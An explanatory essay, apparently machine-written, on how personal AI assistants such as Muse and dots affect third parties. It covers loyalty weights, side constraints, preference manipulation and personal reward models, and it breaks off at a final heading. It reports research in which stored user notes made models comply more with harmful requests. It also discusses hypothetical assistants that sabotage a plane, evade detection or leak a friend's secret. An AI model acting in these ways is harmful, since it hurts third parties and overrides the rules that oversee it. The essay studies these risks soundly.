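# Personal AI assistants and the interests of other people

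## What a personal assistant does and whom it affects

A personal AI assistant is a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language for one person, using that person's messages, calendar, accounts and habits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study from Google DeepMind, defines an advanced assistant as one whose function is to plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in the way the user expects. Older assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa used narrow AI for jobs like producing speech and sorting requests by type. Newer ones run on general-purpose models, so they can take on tasks that nobody programmed them to do.

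The user is the person the assistant serves, and the provider is the company that supplies it. A third party is anyone else it affects, such as a friend whose message it reads, a shop it haggles with, or a rival its user hopes to beat. Third parties didn't sign up for the assistant, often don't know it exists, and can't change its settings.

### What is on sale

Assistants of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, for adults only (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Ortutay explains that a chatbot can help word an email, whereas an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse also books travel, fills in forms and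 negotiates, keeps working after the user closes the app, and is free for most uses.

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* had earlier reported, based on internal data, that within weeks of the launch over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way. The most common use is shopping, followed by connecting Muse to services like email and calendars, which contain other people's information. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December.

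OpenAI unveiled its own always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). At first, only the more expensive ChatGPT plans included dots. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and made them available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI's examples include catching a rise in the user's internet bill and helping to rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one in on a thread (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), which means everyone else on the thread will be writing to the dot too.

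The rivals are less widely available. Anthropic previewed Claude Duet in October, with a waiting list for paying US subscribers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Google made a feature called Tasks in Gemini free in six countries, as Woodward announced on 17 November in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). Google's more ambitious "universal" agent was still in private preview for business customers on 8 October, according to Sood (2026) in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*. Elon Musk's X has had an agent called Grok Bot in beta since August, according to Grantham-Philips (2026) in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

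### How an assistant works

All these products run on a language model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The provider sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting them slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but at this stage its continuations are not always useful. For example, it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer.

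Fine-tuning closes much of that gap. It means further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material, and one common kind relies on human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Nobody can pay people to judge every answer a model might give, so the provider trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

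$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The provider then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher.

Whoever rates a model's responses sets the standard for them. For a general model, the raters are usually a pool of people who have never met the user. A personal fine-tune is a model, or a small add-on to a model's weights, that the provider trains on one person's data or ratings. Its only rater may be the user. If the assistant writes a message to the user's friend, the user can mark it down for being too wordy, but the friend can't rate it.

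Stored memory is simpler. The software saves notes as text, outside the model's weights, and when a new request arrives, it looks up the relevant notes and gives them to the model along with the request. In its launch announcement, Meta gives the example of Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. A user can delete a note like that, but there is no equally simple way to remove a single fact from a model's weights. This is one reason the provider's choice between the two methods matters to the friends.

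A chatbot becomes an agent when its model runs in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a calendar search, a browser or a mail program, and writes a request to use one. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or a question for the user.

Permissions are rules in the surrounding software that determine which tool requests go through. Users of Muse, for instance, choose whether it may only read their email or also send it. Muse stops to ask for the user's approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and a separate program, which Meta calls the Sentinel, has to approve anything that goes out to the internet. Users can loosen these rules. Grantham-Philips reports that one seller had chosen "always allow"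 on Facebook Marketplace, and Muse gave his home address to a buyer without checking with him.

The permissions belong to the user, and nearly all the protections that Meta lists at launch cover the user's passwords, card details, conversations and connected accounts. A pause before an email goes out protects the recipient a little, but only if the user reads the draft with the recipient in mind.

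### Rearranging Friday's dinner

Suppose Ruth is having dinner on Friday with three friends, Ines, Karim and Tom. Something comes up at work, and she types "rearrange Friday's dinner" into her assistant.

The assistant first needs to find out which dinner Ruth means. It searches her messages and finds the group thread, but also a private message in which Ines mentions that she has started medical treatment on Thursdays and hasn't told the others. Ines is a contact, meaning a third party whose messages, details or images are in the user's records. She has an interest in keeping what she told Ruth confidential. She wrote to Ruth, not to the assistant or the company that runs it, and she can't object to their reading her message because she doesn't know it's happening.

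The assistant also keeps a note in memory that Karim eats halal food. The note helps Karim get a meal he can eat, but it also suggests his religion, and it is stored in Ruth's account, where he can neither see nor correct it. Suppose the software also saved a note that Tom has a drinking problem, based on one joke in the group thread. Muse users can tell the agent to forget specific things it has learned, but Tom would have to know about the note and then persuade Ruth to have it removed.

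Then the assistant makes a plan. Ruth is free on Thursday and Sunday. Thursday suits her better but rules out Ines, and Tom would have to pay a babysitter on Sunday. The choice of day settles who bears the inconvenience, even before the assistant sends a message. The assistant might weigh the cost of the babysitter for Tom's sake, only as far as Ruth would mind it, or not at all. How much his evening should count against hers is a moral question, and any plan implies an answer, even if nobody at the provider considered the question.

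Suppose Ruth's assistant writes to her three friends to say the plan is Sunday. If it explains that Thursday is no good because of Ines's treatment, Karim and Tom learn something Ines told only Ruth. If it writes as Ruth, in her chatty style, and apologizes for her "nightmare week", the friends may think Ruth wrote the excuse herself. In the demonstration on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the assistant drafts an email to an investor and then asks the user, "Send from you?" The user decides, and the exchange leaves out the investor's interest in knowing who or what wrote the email.

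Last, Ruth's assistant books a table. The restaurant is a counterparty, meaning a third party the assistant deals with, and it may have an assistant of its own. Its interests are mostly money and honest dealing. While the friends make up their minds, Ruth's assistant could hold tables at three restaurants, then cancel two of the bookings on Sunday afternoon. Ruth would pay nothing, but two restaurants would lose an evening's trade on those tables, and other diners would find no tables free in town. Those diners are third parties too, although they appear in nobody's records and never deal with the assistant. One person who books this way is a nuisance, but if millions of assistants did it, restaurants would probably start to demand deposits from everyone.

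In a nastier version of the story, Ruth has fallen out with Tom and wants the dinner on a night when he works. She might type the same three words and let the assistant infer the rest from its memory of her complaints about him. Tom's trouble is now the purpose of the request, rather than a side effect of Ruth's convenience as in the other versions. An assistant that is very good at inferring what she wants will also be good at serving that purpose. A former partner or a rival for a job can be in Tom's position.

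### Style, values and action

People say loosely that an assistant "represents" its user, and the word covers at least three different things.

An assistant can adapt its style to its user. Muse users name their agent, make an avatar for it and set how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A user may prefer short answers without exclamation marks, for example. Other people have little reason to care about these preferences unless the assistant writes to them in the same style.

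A personal assistant can also adapt its values to the user's, so that it judges what is fair, rude or worth the trouble as the user would. Some people regard a late cancellation as an insult, and others hardly notice one. An assistant that adopts the first view will plan differently from one that adopts the second, and will give different advice about whether the user owes anyone an apology. These differences affect third parties even if the assistant never contacts them.

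A personal assistant can also act for the user by sending messages, making bookings, paying and agreeing to terms. This gives it some of the user's power to change other people's situations, and those people will usually hold the user to what it did.

Any of the three can occur without the others. A human secretary may act for an employer for twenty years without sharing any of the employer's opinions, and a chatbot with no tools can echo its user's opinions without taking any action for them. So evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Even if people are happier with an assistant that matches their tone, it doesn't follow that the assistant should match their grudges. Similarly, a cap on what the assistant may spend doesn't affect the advice it gives.

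### Four parties

Alignment is the field's word for getting an AI system to act on the right goals or values. The usual picture of it has two parties, a person and a machine that should do what the person wants. Gabriel and colleagues think this picture too small for assistants. They set out a relation among four: the assistant, the user, the developer (for consumer products, the provider) and society. An aligned assistant responds properly to the competing claims of users, developers and society. A misaligned one favours one of the four too much at another's expense, and the study distinguishes six ways in which that can happen:

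- the assistant over the user, as when a system manipulates its user in pursuit of some goal of its own;
- the assistant over society, as when that manipulation also spreads misinformation;
- the user over society, as when the technology lets its user dominate other people or push costs onto them;
- the developer over the user, as when the product steers the user towards the developer's ends;
- the developer over society, as when a product benefits its maker while it creates undue risks or weakens valuable institutions;
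- society over the user, as when the assistant unduly limits the user's freedom for the sake of a collective goal such as national security.

Ruth's three restaurant tables are a small example of an assistant putting its user ahead of society, and her move against Tom is a worse one. An assistant could also put its developer ahead of its user. Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's October call that the company expects to charge businesses a fee on transactions that Muse helps bring about. The fee will give Meta a reason to want Muse to favor the shops that pay, though nothing he said implies that it will, and users will have trouble telling whether it does.

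Defenders of strong loyalty to the user can point to the last item on the list. An assistant that questioned Ruth about Tom's babysitter, and then about the restaurant's margins, would interfere with her own dinner plans. Under this framework, that can be as real a failure of alignment as the others, so the framework does not simply favor third parties.

It leaves open what counts as "too much", so people who accept all six items could still disagree about nearly every actual case. A secretary, for example, favours the employer all day, and nobody calls that a malfunction. "Society" is also too broad a label for the people in this story. If the assistant lets slip Ines's treatment to two friends, all the harm falls on Ines and society loses nothing measurable.

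## Deciding how much other people's interests count

A provider has four broad options for how much Tom's babysitter bill should count when Ruth's assistant moves the dinner:

- pure loyalty: only the user's preferences count, so Tom's bill matters only as far as Ruth minds it;
- impartial concern: Tom's costs count exactly as much as Ruth's;
- weighted loyalty: Tom's costs count for something, but less than Ruth's;
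- loyalty inside side constraints: the assistant works for Ruth, but there are some things it will not do to Tom, however much she would gain.

A provider can also combine a weight with side constraints.

### Harriet and her robot

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book about keeping control of AI, illustrates the two extremes with a woman named Harriet and her robot, Robbie. At one extreme, Robbie is loyal only to Harriet. She discovers that her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, but Robbie has already arranged a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane.

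If Harriet cares about other people, she will hate this solution, and a robot that knows her preferences won't choose it. So a purely loyal robot is fairly safe if its owner is decent. If she doesn't care about others, Robbie has no reason not to delay planes or take money from strangers' bank accounts for her.

The law could make Harriet strictly liable for Robbie, meaning that she pays for any harm it does even if she wasn't at fault. Russell thinks this would mostly give Robbie a reason to avoid detection. Suppose a theft brings in $100 and the fine is $500. With a 30% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $150, so the theft is unprofitable. If Robbie can cut that chance to 10%, the expected fine falls to $50 and the theft becomes profitable.

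Much bad behavior is also legal. Russell imagines Robbie, a robot loyal only to Harriet, which cuts in line at the supermarket whenever it can and walks past someone having a heart attack because Harriet's ice cream would melt. He expects that societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes such machines find. He suggests that people mostly leave loopholes alone, either because they understand the moral principles behind the law or because they aren't ingenious enough to find the gaps. A capable, purely loyal assistant can find the gaps and has no reason to follow the principles.

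Now suppose Robbie is impartial. Harriet comes home hungry after working through lunch and asks for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Russell argues that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and it would do no good in Somalia either. He concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society might compensate her for the time Robbie spends on others. This argument is about what people will buy, so it doesn't show that impartial concern is wrong. It also has less force against a robot that cooks the dinner but doesn't interfere with planes.

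The economist Robin Hanson made two objections in a review, *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020). The first is that Russell's compromise shares the flaw of pure loyalty, because if Robbie gives Harriet any more weight than other people, it could still have reason to steal or cut lines for her. The second is that Russell seems to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, Hanson argues, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so robot servants would cause no more cheating than smart human servants do.

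### What a weight on others can and cannot do

Some arithmetic helps to test the claim about weights. Let $G$ be the user's gain from an action, $L$ the total loss to everyone else, and $\lambda$ (lambda) the weight on other people's losses:

$$\text{score} = G - \lambda L$$

The assistant acts if the score is above zero. It is purely loyal at $\lambda = 0$ and impartial at $\lambda = 1$.

Suppose the assistant can move its user to the front of a queue of 40 people. The user gains 10 units of benefit, and each of the 40 loses 0.5, for a total loss of 20. If the assistant gives other people's interests a weight of $\lambda$, the score is $10 - 20\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the score is +6, so the assistant moves its user to the front. It refuses only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

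Now suppose the assistant can move 100 units from a stranger's account to its user's without anyone noticing. The score is $100 - 100\lambda$, which is +80 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and positive for every weight below 1. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the assistant would steal the money (+40) even though it would refuse to jump the queue (−2).

So Hanson is right about weights on their own, which can't rule out every theft. A defender of weights could answer that real thefts harm the victim more than they benefit the thief, because the victim also loses sleep and spends hours on the phone to the bank. If the user gains 100 and the victim loses 150, the assistant refuses at any weight above two-thirds, so a weight of 0.9 would rule out many thefts. But if the victim is a billionaire who loses only 1, even an impartial assistant takes the money.

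Raising the weight above 1 doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a shop owes the user a refund of 100. The refund moves 100 from the shop to the user, so it gets the same score as the theft. Any weight that stops the theft also stops the assistant from claiming the refund. The two cases differ in who is entitled to the money, which neither $G$ nor $L$ measures.

In the comments under Hanson's review, one participant proposed a large penalty for making others worse off than they are now and a small reward for making them better off. Another replied that a penalty for harming is the same as a large weight on helping. That objection fails because a machine can compare outcomes with a starting point. But the proposal still doesn't distinguish the refund from the theft, and it still allows theft if the user gains enough. With a penalty of 5 per unit of harm, a theft that leaves the victim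 100 units worse off goes ahead once the user gains more than 500.

With a side constraint, the assistant instead rules out the actions it may not take, such as theft, before comparing the scores of the rest, so a forbidden action stays ruled out however much the user would gain from it.

Russell would warn that a loyal machine will look for gaps in any list of forbidden actions, and he is probably right. This is a reason to give other people's interests some weight as well. A ban on theft doesn't cover the passer-by with the heart attack, but even with $\lambda = 0.01$ the passer-by's interests outweigh a tub of ice cream. A weight also gives the machine less reason to exploit loopholes, because the losses they cause count against them. Constraints suit grave wrongs that people can describe in advance, while the many small matters that nobody will list are better handled by a weight.

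The source of the user's gain matters too. If Ruth wants the dinner on a night when Tom works, she might gain 15 from her pleasure at his absence while he loses 10. Her plan then scores +5 even at $\lambda = 1$. Russell describes this with a "caring factor", the amount by which one person's happiness rises or falls with another's well-being. It is positive for kind people and negative for sadists. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in proposing that machines ignore sadistic preferences, but notes that envy and pride have much the same mathematical form as sadism and are far more common. An assistant that discounted every wish to do better than someone else would be little use to a person training for a race.

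### Policing by other people's assistants

Hanson's idea that other robots would keep Robbie honest has some merit. When Ruth's assistant deals with a restaurant's assistant, each can check what the other tells it, and restaurants could share a list of customers who hold three tables and cancel two. Assistants also make it easier to complain about small losses. Nobody goes to court over half a unit lost in a queue, but 40 assistants could send 40 complaints with almost no effort.

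But somebody has to notice the offense, and an assistant working for Ines would have no way to find out that Ruth's assistant had read Ines's message. The victim also needs an assistant, and Muse has reached only a small part of the population. If other people's assistants are purely loyal, they have a reason to protect their own users but not a bystander who has no assistant.

The comparison with human servants is also weaker than it looks. A butler may refuse his employer's order to steal because he thinks stealing is wrong, or because he would go to prison. Robbie has neither reason unless its makers build in a substitute, and a substitute for the butler's conscience would be a side constraint or something close to it.

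### Learning what people want

The score is only as accurate as the assistant's estimates of gains and losses. An assistance game is a mathematical model of how a machine could learn to estimate them. Russell explains the simplest version in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The two players are a human and a robot. The robot's job is to maximize the human's payoff, but only the human knows what that payoff depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want, watches what she does, and updates the probabilities. Because it is unsure what she wants, it generally defers to her and avoids disturbing things whose value it doesn't know.

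Slides from a talk by Russell (Future of Life Institute, 2019) contain a worked example. A person values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51 cents, but the robot doesn't know this. She moves first, and can make two paperclips (98 cents), two staples ($1.02) or one of each ($1.00). The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she wants staples and makes 90 of them, for a total value of $46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Her first move is worth two cents less in the second case, but it shows the robot that she is close to indifferent, and she ends up about four dollars ahead.

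When a robot serves one person, the robot and the person want the same result, so she has every reason to teach it honestly. This changes when the robot serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot that tries to maximize a combined measure of everyone's payoffs, such as their sum, while each person wants the best result for themselves. In the experiment, two simulated people in a small grid world each gave one demonstration, and the robot inferred a single set of preferences from both. When their tastes overlapped, the second person did best by behaving honestly. When the first cared only about something that was worthless to the second, the second did better by giving a misleading demonstration.

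A follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) shows how the trick works. Many learning methods in effect average their inputs, so a person can exaggerate until the average is what they want. Suppose an assistant sets the budget for a group dinner by averaging three people's stated limits. Ines and Karim each say $20, and Ruth would like to spend $40. If she answers honestly, the budget is about $27, but she can raise it to $40 by saying $80.

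A better formula won't remove the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, roughly, every method of collective choice is open to this sort of manipulation unless one person dictates the result or there are only two possible results. Fickinger and colleagues also showed that, for one common family of learning methods, a computer can quickly work out the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect these methods from manipulation.

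They did find a partial solution, which is to learn from behavior that has consequences of its own. In a vote with three voters and three options, a voter had a reason to vote strategically for a third of possible preferences. When each voter also had to live with the option they voted for, and cared about this as much as about the group's result, the share fell to a ninth. Their real-life example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In under 24 hours, pranksters got it to include racist remarks in its posts. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for such remarks. By the same logic, Ruth's past restaurant bills are better evidence of her tastes than what she types when she wants to win an argument.

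An assistant can miss important information about people's preferences even when they behave honestly. Suppose two people are choosing among three restaurants. One values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second restaurant has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but it is neither person's favorite. An assistant that only sees each person go to their favorite will never learn that the second restaurant is the best place for them to meet.

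A personal assistant has one user, so Tom and Ines aren't its principals in the way these models assume. But once it puts any weight on their losses, everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate. In *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article in BBC Science Focus, Russell mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being whose joys and miseries are so great that an impartial decision-maker gives it nearly everything. Russell remarks that people could pretend to be utility monsters to get a larger share. The user can exaggerate too. If Ruth says that her errand is desperately urgent, and the assistant then values her gain from jumping the queue at 30 instead of 10, the jump scores +10 even at $\lambda = 1$. A ban on theft is harder to get around by exaggerating, since it doesn't depend on how badly anyone wants the money, although a user can still lie about whose money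 it is.

### Grounds for taking the user's side

People are entitled to spend most of their time and money on their own projects without first proving that nobody needs them more. In his essay on control, Russell says that humans may pursue their own objectives but machines have no such entitlement. If so, an assistant may favor its user because the user is entitled to put their own projects first. Harriet may cook her own dinner while others go hungry, so her assistant, Robbie, may cook it for her. She has no right to delay the plane, so Robbie may not delay it for her.

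This is the best argument for loyalty, but it weakens as assistants make things easier to do. Some of our permissions may be so generous only because using them takes effort. For example, anyone may phone a shop and ask for a discount, and shops put up with it because few people bother. If every customer's assistant asked every day, shops might reasonably want a different rule.

Special relationships are another common reason for partiality. Most people think a parent may save their own child before a stranger's, and that friends owe each other more than they owe strangers. The relationships that matter here are Ruth's own, with Ines, Karim and Tom, because her assistant is not her friend or her mother. They support giving her friends more weight than strangers, with a separate $\lambda$ for each person. They also give Ruth duties. For example, she owes Ines discretion, and an assistant that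 acts for Ruth should help her meet that obligation.

Defenders of strong loyalty can also compare the assistant to a lawyer, who argues one side of a case and leaves the other side's interests to the other side's lawyer. This can work out better for everyone than having two lawyers who each try to be fair. But the argument depends on the other side having a lawyer, a judge deciding the case, and rules binding both lawyers. A tenant's assistant is in a similar position when it writes to a large landlord with its own legal department. Tom, however, has no one representing him and doesn't know that anyone is planning against him.

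The tenant's case also shows the problem with giving other people's interests a high weight. In practice, the provider will usually choose the weight $\lambda$. If the assistant softened the tenant's complaint to spare the landlord without telling her, it would be overruling her on a question where she is in the right, and she might never find out. People with little money or confidence have the most to gain from an assistant that is firmly on their side.

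### Grounds for limits

Rights are the simplest ground for limits. The stranger in the theft case has a claim to the money regardless of how much anyone else would enjoy it. A utilitarian, who judges actions by total well-being, can reach nearly the same conclusion. Russell discusses the old objection that utilitarians would take one person's organs to save five, and answers that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. One hidden theft creates no such insecurity, but a provider sets a policy for millions of assistants, and a policy of stealing whenever it would increase total well-being would make people afraid of losing their money.

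*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a machine that simply satisfies people's preferences may be pursuing the wrong goal, because preferences shift with context and over time and derive from deeper values and reasons. The paper also rejects adding up everyone's preferences, because some choices are hard to compare even for one person, let alone between people, and because a single system that optimized for all of humanity would give its builders enormous power.

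Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning an assistant with the standards of its role, meaning what people expect of a good assistant. Such an assistant respects its user's autonomy and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard options is better. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger, and it might refuse if asked to cause harm directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that ordinary training already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge answers against standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than just reporting what they would enjoy. This is less true of a personal fine-tune whose only rater is the user.

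To decide what the standards should be, they use contractualism, the view that the right rules are those that people could agree on, or that nobody could reasonably reject. The queue example shows how this differs from putting a weight on other people's interests. If we compare the user with one other person in the queue, the user's gain of 10 far exceeds that person's loss of 0.5. But a rule that lets assistants jump queues applies to all 41 people in the line. If each of them jumps once, each gains 10 but loses 0.5 every time one of the other 40 jumps, for a net loss of 10. Everyone therefore has reason to reject the rule, including the user who wanted to go first, and this conclusion doesn't require choosing a value for $\lambda$.

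Agreement isn't always so easy, since people who never stand in queues, or whose time is worth a great deal, might see things differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that designers can use the rules people would hypothetically agree to, and that people are more likely to agree on a few norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's well-being. That seems right for theft but much less clear for the babysitter. Relying on hypothetical agreement also means somebody has to decide what Tom would have accepted. If the provider decides, it has a commercial reason to guess in favor of the person who pays for the assistant.

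Strict limits can also do harm. If Harriet collapses and the nearest defibrillator is in a neighbor's locked garage, few people would want Robbie to stand outside because of a rule against breaking in. A provider can write an exception for emergencies, but that gives a user who wants something from the garage a reason to make up an emergency.

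## Fitting a model to one person within limits

Bounded personal alignment means fitting an assistant to one person's preferences within limits that the person cannot remove. For example, a provider might want an assistant that is loyal to Ruth but will not do certain things to her friends, whatever her preferences. The provider can put Ruth's preferences in the text the model reads, in a separate formula that scores its replies, in a small add-on to its weights, or in the weights themselves. With each successive option, it becomes harder for the provider to tell whether the limits still hold.

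### Instructions and memory

The shallowest method changes only the text that the model reads. Ruth types "be blunt, skip the pleasantries", or the software supplies its stored notes about her. One sentence can be enough data, and the only extra computing is for reading a longer prompt. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that Google DeepMind had already extended the amount a model can read at once to 10 million tokens (word fragments), enough for a user's whole profile.

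The provider keeps most of its control because every user gets the same weights. It can test the model once, place its own instructions ahead of Ruth's, and delete a note that causes trouble.

But harmless notes about a user can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) created ten fictional users whose chat histories covered routines, hobbies and work. They gave the same harmful requests to five language models, first with no memory and then with three notes about the user, retrieved by each of five memory systems in turn. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of the requests without memory and 25% to 29% with notes. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 9% to between 21% and 31%. Compliance rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system, and the smallest rise was from 23% to 27%, for GPT-4o-mini.

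Guo and colleagues call this "intent legitimation," meaning that the notes make a harmful request look innocent. In their example, the user likes hiking, so the model interprets a dangerous request as a question about campfires. When they added conversations on one theme, such as money trouble, compliance rose mainly for harmful requests on a related theme. Ruth's stored complaints about Tom could likewise make a request to cause him trouble look like a reasonable response to his behavior.

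They also tested a defense. Before the model uses its notes, the software picks out any that might excuse the request and adds a reminder not to use personal information as a justification. With GPT-4o-mini and three of the memory systems, this cut harmful compliance by about 27% on average, roughly back to the level without memory. However, one system's score for answering questions from memory fell by almost a fifth. All these tests used single requests to chat models without tools, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to current agents.

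### A personal reward model

A provider can also give each user a personal reward, a formula that scores replies as that user would. The usual version is a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_i w_{u,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ a possible reply. The features $\phi_i$ measure qualities of the reply, such as its length or bluntness, and the weights $w_{u,i}$ record how much user $u$ likes or dislikes each one.

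Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues argue for fitting a model to each person in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that always gives the majority's favorite disappoints the same 49% every time. Their method learns reward features from many people's ratings and then freezes them. A new user ranks pairs of replies, and the software fits only that user's weights on the features, using the same formula as for ordinary raters. *FaST* (2025) describes a reward of the same form, and its system also learns only the user's weights.

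Fitting a model to one person takes little data. Barreto and colleagues invented users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text. After ten ranked pairs from a new user, their method predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance given the same ten examples in their prompts. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) need only 10 to 20 questions because they always ask about the pair that will reduce their uncertainty the most. They note that a separate model for each user typically needs thousands of data points. In their test with real users, the personalized answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

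That comparison can't show how much of the gain was personal, because a reward that suited everybody better would also beat the default. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to that user, and fitted both to two large collections of real people's ratings. In one collection, the shared part raised accuracy on new pairs from 64% to 67%. Removing the individual part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even for people who had rated more than 200 pairs. In the other collection, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than another user's weights did.

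The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. When the researchers gave simulated users opposing tastes, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 percentage points. The method may still miss weaker tastes, or tastes that don't fit a weighted sum. The people studied were rating a chatbot's answers, and they might differ more over what an assistant should write to their friends. Still, a provider that keeps the personal part small may give up less than one would expect from the case for personalization.

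### Putting a cap on harm

In this invented example, Ruth's personal reward has three features, each scored from 0 to 1: bluntness, warmth, and how much the reply reveals of other people's private details. From her ratings, the software has learned the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. She likes bluntness a lot, hardly cares about warmth, and somewhat enjoys gossip.

Tom asks why dinner has moved from Thursday. Reply A tells him about Ines's treatment, and its features are (0.9, 0.2, 0.9). Reply B says only that Thursday didn't suit everyone, and its features are (0.9, 0.2, 0.1).

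$$r(A) = 0.8(0.9) + 0.1(0.2) + 0.3(0.9) = 1.01$$

$$r(B) = 0.8(0.9) + 0.1(0.2) + 0.3(0.1) = 0.77$$

The rating formula gives Ruth only about a 56% chance of picking A over B when the gap is 0.24, so she is close to indifferent. But an assistant that always sends the highest-scoring reply would tell Tom about the treatment every time.

If the provider caps the third feature at 0.3, the assistant can't send A and sends B instead. Ruth's score falls by 0.24. The formula leaves out Ines's gain because it measures only what Ruth likes.

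The cap has to stay outside Ruth's weights. Barreto and colleagues note that a provider can easily add hand-made features for things like safety. But if her ratings also set the weight on that feature, she can teach the assistant to treat other people's privacy as worthless, or to enjoy invading it, as the 0.3 does here. (A personal reward can also learn that she likes flattery.)

The provider can simply use the reward to choose among replies that the model has already written, or it can train the model to maximize the reward. A full version of the training problem looks like this:

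$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[h_k(x,y)\big] \le c_k \;\text{ for each } k$$

The model after training is $\pi$, and the base model is $\pi_0$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over requests and replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the base model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Each $h_k$ is a score for one kind of harm, and $c_k$ is the cap on that score.

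The drift penalty protects third parties only by accident. Without the caps, the best solution makes each reply's probability proportional to its probability under the base model times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the base model would send A 10% of the time and B otherwise. The trained model sends A about 12% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 55% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. A high $\beta$ keeps Ines's secret fairly safe, but it also stops the model from learning to be blunt, because the penalty applies to all changes alike.

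A cap on average harm has a loophole too. If the average score for private details may not exceed 0.3, the assistant can send A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. This obeys the cap and raises Ruth's average reward to 0.83, but one friend in four still learns Ines's secret. An average may be good enough for small harms such as slightly curt emails. Ines needs a cap that applies to every reply, because a secret can't be taken back once it is told.

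Even that cap is only as good as the harm score. A model that looks for medical words might give "Thursdays are hard for Ines at the moment" a low score, and Tom could still guess. Fixed weights are also crude. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) observes that people's preferences change with the context, but that most existing work assumes they stay the same. Ruth may like gossip when she is alone with her assistant but hate for it to reach the group thread, and a single weight can't represent both preferences.

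### Add-ons and full copies

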